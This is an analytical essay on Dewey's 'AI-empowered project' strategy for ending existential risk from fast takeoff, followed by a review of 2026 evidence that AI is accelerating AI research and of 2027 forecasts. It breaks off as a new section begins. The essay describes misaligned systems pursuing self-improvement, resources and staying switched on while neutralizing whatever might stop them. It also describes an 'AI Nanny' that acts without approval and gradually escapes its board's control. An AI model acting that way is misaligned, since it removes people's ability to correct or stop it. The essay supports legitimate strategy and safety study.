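# Strategic questions for AI-empowered projects in a fast takeoff, and how to rank them

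## What is an AI-empowered project, and what is it meant to do?

An AI-empowered project is a group of people who use powerful AI, under their own direction, to end or greatly reduce the risk that an AI project causes an existential catastrophe through a fast takeoff. The group might be a company, a government laboratory or a consortium of states. The name comes from Daniel Dewey, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. In *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, Dewey (2015) asked how the world could get out of a period in which every new AI project puts human survival at risk. He found four classes of strategy that could plausibly work, including the AI-empowered project.

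### Basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An engineered virus that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe. So would a world tyranny that no later generation could overthrow, even if it killed nobody. A war that killed a tenth of the world's people would not count as one if the survivors could rebuild.

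An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research, which packs years of progress into months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it (quoted in Müller 2016, *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*). Suppose an AI system takes over a laboratory's research and designs its successor in six months. The successor works twice as fast, so it designs the next system in three months, and that system designs another in six weeks. If each generation kept halving the time, an unlimited number of generations would fit into a single year, so something has to break the pattern, such as a shortage of chips, experiments that take a fixed time to run, or good ideas becoming harder to find. Disagreements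 about intelligence explosions are mostly about how far AI would advance before that happened.

*What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (Dewey, 2014), a set of slides from the year before the chapter, defines the explosion as "fast, repeated self-improvement to super-intelligence". This definition includes reaching superintelligence, but it is more useful to treat that separately from the acceleration. An explosion could stop before AI reaches superintelligence, and AI could also improve suddenly for some other reason, such as one discovery that makes existing computers far more productive.

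In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman in months or less, too quickly for institutions to respond at their normal pace. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose scheme *Redefining Fast Takeoff* summarizes, classifies takeoffs as slow, medium or fast by the calendar time between those two levels. Suppose a regulator needs eighteen months to draft a rule, hear objections and bring it into force. It would have time to replace a failed rule during a ten-year takeoff, but would still be drafting its first when a four-month takeoff ended. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the duty of states to regulate AI, argues that a fast takeoff would leave very little time to solve the control problem if it had not already been solved. It also acknowledges that a fast takeoff may not be achievable, because self-improvement could run into diminishing returns.

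The control problem is how to make a very capable AI do what its developers intend. Müller takes an example from Omohundro, another contributor to the volume, in which a program whose only goal is to win chess games has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, since resources help it win. Dewey's slides describe how this sort of error could lead to catastrophe without anyone intending harm. Somebody runs a system with very powerful inference and planning, and misuses it by accident, for example by stating the goal badly. The system then pursues things that help with almost any goal, such as improving itself, acquiring resources and staying switched on. Eventually the side effects become global, as the system spreads its infrastructure and neutralizes whatever might stop it.

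### The survival argument

Dewey starts from the claim that if, at some future point, each AI development project carries some existential risk from fast takeoff, then humanity's chance of survival decays exponentially for as long as that remains true. That stretch of time is the risk period.

The arithmetic is short. Let p be the chance that any one project causes a catastrophe. Humanity survives one project with probability 1 − p, two projects with probability (1 − p)², and n projects with probability

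(1 − p)^n.

If p is 2%, a figure chosen for illustration and not as an estimate, the chance of survival after 35 projects is about 49%. Halving the risk of every project would be a great achievement for safety researchers, but it would only move the point of even odds from about 35 projects to about 70. The table compares both cases with a third, in which each project carries the full 2% risk but the risk period ends after the tenth project.

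| Projects so far | Survival at p = 2% | Survival at p = 1% | Survival at p = 2%, risk period ends after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 82% |
| 35 | 49% | 70% | 82% |
| 70 | 24% | 49% | 82% |
| 100 | 13% | 37% | 82% |

From the twenty-first project onward, the world that halved its risk per project and kept running projects is worse off than the world that ran the higher risk ten times and then stopped. Müller remarks that a 3% chance of a crash would be reason enough to get off a plane. In Dewey's setting, the passengers have to take another flight for every new project, and at a 3% risk per flight, their chance of surviving them all falls below 50% on the twenty-third.

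The same arithmetic can be used to estimate roughly when a dangerous remedy is worth the risk. Suppose an AI-empowered project could permanently end the risk period, but had a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe itself. Five more ordinary projects, each with a 2% chance of causing it, would carry slightly less total risk, and six would carry slightly more. On these numbers, the remedy is worth the risk only if the world would otherwise see at least six more projects.

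Some people reject the conditional at its first step. Bishop, writing in the same volume as Dewey, holds that there is no good reason to worry about existential risk from AI, because machines will lack consciousness, understanding and insight and so will never reach the necessary abilities. If so, p is zero and there is no risk period to end. The argument is weakest where it infers a lack of ability from a lack of consciousness. Nate Soares, who became head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2015, addressed this inference that June in a public question session, *I am Nate Soares, AMA!* (Soares 2015). He suspected that a system can steer the world toward a goal without any inner experience, much as the chess computer Deep Blue played without being sentient. If so, AI's lack of consciousness would not protect us from it.

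### What happens when the assumptions go

The formula is exact only if projects are independent, p is constant and new projects never stop coming, and none of these conditions is likely to hold.

The risks of real projects are correlated rather than independent, because projects share methods, suppliers and staff. They also face the same control problem, and nobody can be sure how hard it is. Say there is a 50% chance that it is easy and every project is safe, and a 50% chance that it is hard and every project carries a 4% risk. The average risk of one project is still 2%, but survival after 35 projects is now about 62% and never drops below 50%. Generally, when projects share an uncertain p, long-run survival is higher than it would be if each project independently carried the average p. This is only limited reassurance, because in the hard world survival decays about twice as fast as it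 would at a 2% risk per project, and that is the only world in which anybody needs an AI-empowered project.

Letting p change matters more. Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, treats disasters in general and writes the constant-risk model in continuous time: if dangerous events arrive at a rate λ and each causes extinction with probability p, the probability of surviving to time t is exp(−pλt). With five projects a year at 2% each, the chance of survival would fall to about 50% in seven years. Sandberg then points out that indefinite survival is possible if the hazard falls fast enough. For an endless series of projects, this means that the sum of the individual risks must stay finite. If the risk starts at 2% and halves with each project, humanity's chance of surviving all of them is about 96%. If the risk falls more slowly, as 2% divided by the project's number,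 the chance of survival tends to zero, but it is still about 75% after a million projects. Steady progress in safety could therefore largely end the risk period without anyone ending it on a particular day.

The risk per project could also rise. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, note that Manhattan Project scientists wrote a report on whether a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, while later programmes elsewhere took less care. Something similar could plausibly happen with AI, because less careful groups can afford it as it gets cheaper, though a few episodes from one technology are weak evidence. If p starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each project, the cumulative risk reaches 50% at about the twenty-third project instead of the thirty-fifth.

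Another reason not to treat p as fixed comes from Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in a note published by Dewey's institute. They argue that technical safety researchers may reasonably assume a fast takeoff, since that is where early work matters most. They think it is a mistake to do the same when choosing a strategic direction, because the choice may change how likely a fast takeoff is. This concern applies with some force to an AI-empowered project, because a group that races to build a self-improving system in order to stop other people's may cause the fast takeoff it fears.

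Whether new projects ever stop depends largely on what counts as a project. If only five groups on Earth could ever afford to build such a system, and each built one, the chance of survival at a 2% risk per project would be about 90%, and no later projects would add to the risk. But in earlier slides, Dewey described accidents becoming likely over many *uses* of a powerful system. Uses run into the millions, and at a risk of one in a million per use, the chance of surviving a million uses is about 37%. The risk period might also end without anyone planning it. Soares expected a single system or power to dominate in the long run, which would stop the sequence of gambles, whether the outcome was good or bad.

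So the exponential curve is best read as describing what happens if the world goes on as before, with no learning and no last project. Without those assumptions, the argument still supports the weaker but still important claim that something has to end the sequence of projects, unless the risk per project falls quickly toward zero or the number of projects stays small.

### Three conditions on a strategy

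Dewey sets three conditions that an effective strategy will probably have to meet.

A strategy needs to be resilient to possible government involvement, such as nationalized projects, regulation or restriction. For example, a plan for a private company to build the decisive system fails if a ministry takes over the company in the final year and pursues different goals, and secret national programmes would defeat a plan that relies on a treaty. Dewey also lists governments' incentives and abilities to reduce the risk as something a strategy could draw on.

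A strategy also has to account for the difficulty of solving some form of the control problem, in addition to developing AI. If safety work makes a careful project take a year longer than a careless one, the careful project must start at least a year ahead of its nearest rival, slow the rival down, or learn to do the safety work faster.

Many projects will be unable or unwilling to make that investment. This condition rules out the most natural plan, which is to solve the control problem and publish the answer. Suppose a complete solution were free to all, nine projects in ten used it and became perfectly safe, and the tenth skipped it and ran a 20% risk. The average risk would be 2% again, with even odds after about 35 projects. Turchin and colleagues distinguish local solutions, which make a particular AI safe, from global solutions, which ensure that no AI anywhere is dangerous. An AI-empowered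 project needs a local solution for its own system and must then turn it into a global one.

### Four classes of strategy

Based on these considerations, Dewey identifies four classes of strategy that could plausibly end the risk period. The classes come from his paper, and the illustrations here are only meant to make them concrete.

International coordination means that states agree to restrict or merge dangerous projects and can check that everyone complies, for example by placing inspectors at every large computing centre.

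A sovereign AI pursues long-range aims in the world on its own authority, without a project directing it. Turchin and colleagues take Dewey's term to mean a superintelligent AI that acts independently on a global scale. Its builders would give it aims that include keeping humanity safe from other AI, and then leave it to pursue them.

In an AI-empowered project, people stay in charge and use an extraordinarily capable AI as a tool. The project's members might decide to use it to find every hidden training run on Earth, design inspection equipment that rival states would trust, or do the research that makes a safe method cheaper than an unsafe one.

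The last class is a decisive technological advantage gained without powerful AI, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. For example, a state with a reliable defence against nuclear missiles and complete surveillance of the planet could perhaps forbid dangerous AI projects by itself.

The classes overlap in practice. Asked about Dewey's paper in the 2015 session, Soares said that he mostly agreed with it but saw only two routes to success: an aligned AI powerful enough to prevent intelligence explosions in unsafe systems, or a very large amount of global coordination. He thought both were very hard and the first slightly more promising. The first could be either a sovereign AI or an AI-empowered project, and Dewey, who joined the discussion, read him as weakly favouring one or both of those over coordination. Dewey himself was more guarded. He thought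 that all the strategies looked really hard to achieve, that none was strongly favoured, and that people should keep their options open, including options nobody had yet thought of. These are the opinions of two people in neighbouring institutes, given when thinking on the subject was at an early stage, so they are limited evidence about which strategy is best.

A hard case shows where the line is between a tool and a sovereign. Turchin and colleagues discuss an "AI Nanny", a global control system that does not improve itself but can prevent the creation of dangerous AIs. Soares thought a similar system was plausible but difficult to achieve. It would be a first AI strong enough to block all intelligence explosions and built not to undergo one. A project might build such a system and give it one standing order, to stop any training run above a certain size. Because a fast takeoff leaves no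 time for a committee to decide, the system would detect and shut down forbidden runs within minutes, without asking for approval. The project's board would review the system's record once a month, and could change the order or switch the system off.

By the definitions used here, the Nanny is the instrument of an AI-empowered project, because its aim is narrow and people can revise or withdraw its authority. It looks sovereign only because nobody directs its individual actions. It would become sovereign once no one could withdraw its authority, and this can happen without any visible change. If the board comes to believe that a single day without the Nanny would mean catastrophe, it will never use the switch and will have lost control in practice. The classification therefore depends on who can overrule the system and whether they would dare to do so. If an international collaboration builds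 the Nanny, an arrangement that Turchin and colleagues call an "AI CERN" after the European physics laboratory, the case also belongs to international coordination.

A sovereign AI must have good aims from the start, since nobody will be able to correct them. An AI-empowered project can work with a more modest solution to the control problem, an AI that does what its operators intend, but the outcome then depends on the operators. Rob Bensinger, who answered some questions in the Soares session, described a tradeoff between making an AI resist misuse when its users are wrong and making it accept correction when the AI is wrong. An AI-empowered project chooses the second, which increases the danger that its members, or whoever seizes the project from them, will abuse their power. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, later made a related distinction between misalignment risks,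 which concern whether AI systems reliably do what people want, and strategic risks, which concern how influential actors react to advanced AI. An AI-empowered project has to survive both kinds, and it is itself one of the influential actors. Turchin and colleagues object that treating the first AI as a tool for taking over the world gives everyone a motive to militarize AI.

### The questions that decide whether the strategy is sound

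The early lists of open questions were mostly about the technology. In slides from 2014, Dewey asked for more concrete mechanisms of an intelligence explosion, better models of which resources drive it, and ways to predict, prevent or contain one in its early stages. Soares named as key uncertainties how many major insights were still missing, how many of them would come from studying the brain, how many more slumps AI research would go through, how large the leader's lead would be, and whether there would be an arms race. Only the last two bear directly on what a project should do with its AI after building it. In *Three areas of research on the superintelligence control problem*, Dewey (2015) listed strategy as a separate area from technical foresight and system design, and most of the open questions about AI-empowered projects are strategic.

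Dewey's conditional matters only if a fast takeoff is a real possibility, so we need to ask how likely one is and how fast it would be. We also need to ask how much of all existential risk comes from a fast takeoff, because a project that completely ended the resulting risk period would not reduce the risk from engineered pandemics or nuclear war unless it dealt with those too. The value of ending this period depends on how much value a permanent fall in risk would protect. Even if that is very great, another aim might be better, such as buying time for slower institutions. The last questions are whether a single project could end the risk period and how much conflict or concentration of power that would cause.

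Once AI systems can do research, people also have to decide which problems to give them first and which can safely wait for more capable AI. Nobody has time to study everything beforehand, so a group considering this strategy needs a way to rank its open questions. Ranking is worthwhile only where an answer would change what somebody does.

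## How likely is a fast takeoff, and how fast would it be?

Dewey's survival argument assumes that each AI project carries some risk from fast takeoff. In 2015, there was almost nothing to measure that could test this assumption. As of December 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, and outside evaluators have judged that one of those companies is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. That is still much slower than a fast takeoff, which would require the acceleration to keep causing further acceleration for long enough. People disagree about whether it can.

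### The feedback loop

New chips take years to design and manufacture, but a better training method can be used almost immediately. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) therefore focuses on an explosion driven by software alone, meaning better data, algorithms, code and research processes running on much the same computers. It describes a feedback loop in which AI systems that get better at research enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds even better AI systems.

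Older technologies had feedback loops too. For instance, better chips run better chip-design software. But people still did most of the designing, so each improvement sped up only a small part of the work. As AI takes over more of the research, each improvement speeds up a larger part of it.

The AI research workforce could number in the millions. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) a day. On one set of research tasks, models used about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, so the low end is two million, compared with the thousands of people whom the leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI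 would cost no more to run than today's systems. The copies would also think alike and queue for the same computers to test their ideas, so 20 million of them would be worth much less than 20 million independent researchers.

Automation is well advanced but incomplete. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent to over 80% between January 2025 and May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. OpenAI and Google also say that AI assists with nearly all their technical work. But AI's share of the work doesn't measure how much it speeds up research, because a company could hand over all its coding to AI and still wait just as long for its experiments to finish. AI also can't yet do some tasks. GPT-6, for example, fails some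 of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

### Returns to research effort

If AI did all the research, progress would speed up or slow down depending on whether the growth of the research workforce outweighed the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The returns to research effort, r, measure which effect is stronger.

Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of effective research labour. Then

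dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here λ measures how much extra labour adds to the rate of discovery, and β measures how quickly discoveries get harder as software improves. After full automation, better software means more or better researchers, so E is proportional to A in the model. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and r is λ/β.

If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, so the growth rate falls over time. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and the growth rate stays constant. While r is above 1, each doubling of software quality arrives sooner than the last, but r can't stay above 1 forever because computation has physical limits.

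The best available estimates of r come from a 2025 analysis by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaged across the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, their estimate of the current pace for software improvements alone. After nine doublings, which take about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

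The table applies the same formula to other values of r, keeping β at 1.01.

| r | Length of the ninth doubling | Time for all nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 years | 9 years |
| 1.0 | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
| 1.2 | 6 weeks | 2.1 years |
| 1.39 | 2 weeks | 17 months |
| 1.9 | under a day | 10 months |

Under the equation, progress is ten times as fast after 17 months and nine doublings. Those doublings would take 3.4 years at today's pace, so the world would have gained only about two years on the present trend. The equation also fits every later doubling into less than two more months, so it must fail at some point. A failure at around the tenth doubling would mean a burst of progress that institutions might just about keep up with, while a failure at the thirtieth would mean a fast takeoff. We can't tell which to expect from historical estimates of r, because economists have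 tested such models against growth of a few per cent a year, and nobody has ever observed research growing at anything like these rates.

The estimates of r are themselves uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would slow down. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers in a field, which is a rough proxy. A more serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period they studied. Some progress that looks like the result of better ideas may have depended on bigger computers, in which case r would be lower once compute grew more slowly. The estimates could also be too low. Most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and they treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary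 ones. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a genius, that equivalence understates what smarter AI would contribute.

So r is more likely than not to be above 1 on the evidence we have, but a modest correction for compute would be enough to bring the lowest central estimate below 1.

### What could slow it down

The 17-month calculation allows for ideas getting harder to find. It leaves out everything else that could hold research back.

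Compute is probably the most important of these, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Suppose a new training method has to be tried at 1% of the size of the largest training runs. When those runs grow tenfold, each trial needs ten times as much compute, so a fixed stock of chips can run only a tenth as many. A 2025 analysis by Whitfill and Wu, which Chan and colleagues discuss, suggests that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest runs. More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest runs by the same proportion. But nobody knows whether experiments do have to grow. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and an automated workforce might get much better at it.

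Data could also run short. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly got around this by having models attempt problems and learn from whether their answers are right. This method suits AI research, since an AI can change some code, run it and see whether the result improved. It suits biology less well, because feedback comes from slow and expensive experiments. An intelligence explosion could therefore produce AI that is far better than humans at AI research but much less capable at medical work.

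Tasks that are hard to automate limit the speed-up. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their present speed, the whole process can become at most ten times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly. The limit rises as AI takes over more of the remaining work. Davidson and co-authors showed in a theoretical paper of July 2026 that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle produce explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. There is little evidence on which tasks will take longest to automate.

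Training time could also slow a takeoff. The largest training runs can last three months or more. If every new generation of AI needed such a run, there would be at most four generations a year, and each would have to be an enormous improvement for the takeoff to be fast. Ord's 2026 paper *The dynamics of intelligence explosions* examines in theory how the time between rounds of research affects an explosion. A fixed wait between rounds would rule out the endlessly shrinking doubling times of the simple equation. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by finding ways to train faster, but it is unclear how much either can shorten it.

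These frictions can matter even if they only slow an explosion. If a compute shortage stretched the takeoff from six months to four years, AI would end up just as powerful, but governments would have several more budgets, elections and rounds of rule-making in which to respond.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The best direct evidence of acceleration comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic invited METR to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a small news site, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI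 use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The public evidence for this comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

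The estimate depends on how the benchmarks are analysed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. One explanation for the lower figure is that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Messy work, where nobody can grade the answer automatically, may also have sped up much less.

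METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, and found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that it might soon do so.

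Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a notice that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to estimate r or judge whether compute will run short. The assessment is therefore much better evidence that progress has sped up than it is for any claim about what happens next.

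Anthropic's public statements seem to have understated how much AI was speeding up its research, even though the company was preparing to sell shares and so had a reason to exaggerate. In August, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version of the same document and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

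### Did AI cause the acceleration?

If AI caused the acceleration, more capable AI should bring more of it, but if the cause was something else, the pace could stay at its new level or fall back. METR's 80% is a guess based largely on evidence that only its own staff have seen, and there are two good objections to it.

The first comes from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who points out on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page of short comments begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models went through a very similar change that year. Their rate of improvement roughly doubled when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic got the same one-time boost a year later. Epoch AI,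 the research group behind the capabilities index, also found a clear acceleration in several measures around the time reasoning models appeared, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

This would explain the sudden change of pace in late 2025 quite well, and METR suspects that other causes were at work then. It explains less well why METR, which had access to the internal data, credited AI with most of the acceleration still under way a year later. We can't tell how strong METR's reasons were, because they are redacted.

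The second objection is that some of the acceleration comes from extra compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to buy them more computers. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from experimental compute. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone would make progress about 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both would make it twice as fast. Once he allows for extra experimental compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Companies' revenue, which can pay for more computers, has also grown quickly. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew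 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026.

A software-driven explosion has to keep going on a roughly fixed stock of chips. If Anthropic needed many more computers to double its pace, it will need many more again to redouble it, and factories can't supply them within weeks. AI may deserve some credit for the past year's added compute too, since it made the purchase worthwhile, but that doesn't support the case for such an explosion.

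### How much faster are the researchers?

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubling in the overall rate of progress implies a much larger increase in what each researcher gets done. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Overall capability depends on training compute as well as software, so if only software has sped up, it must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps two to three times as fast after allowing for uncertainty about AI's share. Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and experimental compute has not accelerated, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in software progress, or about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the required gain in labour to around ten times.

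Cotra defines a tenfold gain as AI helping as much as if each employee lived through ten days for every day outside. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this serial labour acceleration, and doubts an earlier figure of fourfold. Kwa (2026), also of METR, estimated productivity from the amount of code merged. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the code was of equal quality, every model Kwa tried implied that researchers were more than twice as productive.

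Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, close to the tenfold gain that the calculation requires. Cotra finds this agreement striking, but it is weaker support than it looks. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because people answer such questions unreliably. And if Tadepalli is right about the extra computers, the required gain is well below tenfold, and staff who report twelvefold are overestimating.

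The calculation does show why the length of a speed-up matters as evidence about r. To keep progress at twice its old pace, the gain from AI must keep growing, because the easy discoveries run out. A company that stayed at double speed for several years without faster growth in compute would already have shown that AI was overcoming diminishing returns. One year at double speed, with compute growing, would be much weaker evidence. Chan and colleagues, citing a July 2026 paper by Cunningham and co-authors, say that productivity gains had not yet reached the level at which acceleration would sustain itself, but that newer systems were probably approaching it.

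### A forecast for 2027

METR's assessment led several forecasters to revise their dates sharply. Five days later, the AI Futures Project, known for its 2025 intelligence explosion scenario *AI 2027*, published the most detailed revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It forecasts two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which is roughly an AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually every task and so could automate all white-collar work. All the forecasters in the update now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they give top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the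 most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

They first calculated from METR's numbers that if progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the change, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 is 1.74). They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
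|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own productivity gains | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model of a software-only explosion by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
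| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The six dates are close together, but they are not six independent pieces of evidence. Most of the methods use data from Anthropic or METR's analysis of it, so an error there would shift several dates at once. The earliest date deserves the least weight. Even Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of this size by November, so the group kept only its model's most extreme runs when it selected those that matched. Those are the wrong runs if the true figure is 1.3. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. Lifland and colleagues say that the model was wrong and that their analysis of why is preliminary.

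The forecast is that a superhuman AI researcher is likely during 2027, with a 35–65% chance of AI that beats experts at nearly everything before the year ends. The forecasters must therefore expect the step between the two to take only months in many cases, which is close to expecting a fast takeoff. That expectation depends on r staying above 1 after humans are out of the loop, which no data from 2026 can show.

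Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows AI closely, is somewhat more cautious. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) was surprised mainly that other people were surprised, since the companies had been saying much the same thing for months. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%. If nobody slows down, Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, to see none by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, even though past observations are noisy and a small change in the rate of acceleration can move the date a long way. The disagreement makes little practical difference, because a plan that needs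 five years without major disruption fails under either forecast.

### What the disagreements are about

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from people dating different events. Mowshowitz distinguishes several, including when AI takes over AI research, when it has some effect on the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These could be years apart. Someone could consistently expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and no fast takeoff at all, if they thought r would then be 0.8. "Twice as fast" is also ambiguous, since the same facts might mean a doubling of overall progress, a tripling of software progress and a tenfold gain for each researcher. Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration depends partly on the choice of baseline, because it compares overall progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks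 the company has already crossed this threshold, while Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The dispute over r is about how quickly good ideas run out when research labour grows and nothing else does. People who accept the historical estimates expect acceleration to continue after full automation, while those who think growing compute inflated the estimates expect a burst of progress that fades. Someone could believe that r is 1.9 and still expect bottlenecks to make takeoff slow, because experiments need ever larger computers or because people must approve each training run. nostalgebraist's objection is separate from both issues and concerns what caused the acceleration that has already happened.

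On present evidence, a fast takeoff soon after the full automation of AI research is a serious possibility, supported by both the estimates of r and a year of faster progress at Anthropic. But neither justifies a precise probability, because the estimates of r come from a time when humans did the research and compute was growing fast, and humans still direct the most important work at Anthropic.

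The coming year should narrow the range. If Anthropic's change of pace was a late one-time boost from reasoning models, its scores should keep rising at about the present rate through 2027. If AI is driving the acceleration and the effect compounds, progress should accelerate again, to three or four times the old rate, and other companies with similar models should see the same. A second acceleration would be convincing evidence of compounding only if growth in the company's experimental compute had not sped up to match. The most informative observation would therefore be the doubling time of software efficiency alongside the growth of experimental compute. If the doubling time fell from 4.5 months to three and then to two while compute grew no faster than before, it would be very hard to believe that diminishing returns or a shortage of chips would prevent an explosion. If the doubling time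 shortened only when the company bought more computers, Tadepalli's explanation would look right.

Companies hold those numbers, and Anthropic redacted its own. Public benchmarks are a poor substitute, and they are getting worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Once models get nearly every question right, a benchmark can no longer show an acceleration. Records of discoveries may stay informative for longer. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had raised the rate of discovery. Anyone can repeat their analysis without a company's permission.

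## How much of existential risk comes from a fast takeoff?

A fast takeoff could be unlikely and still account for most existential risk, or likely and account for only a small part because most of the danger lies elsewhere. Nobody has measured this share, and people who argue about it can mean two different things by it.

### Two fractions

The fast-world share is the proportion of existential catastrophes that happen in worlds where takeoff is fast. The avoidable share is the proportion that would not happen if takeoff were slow.

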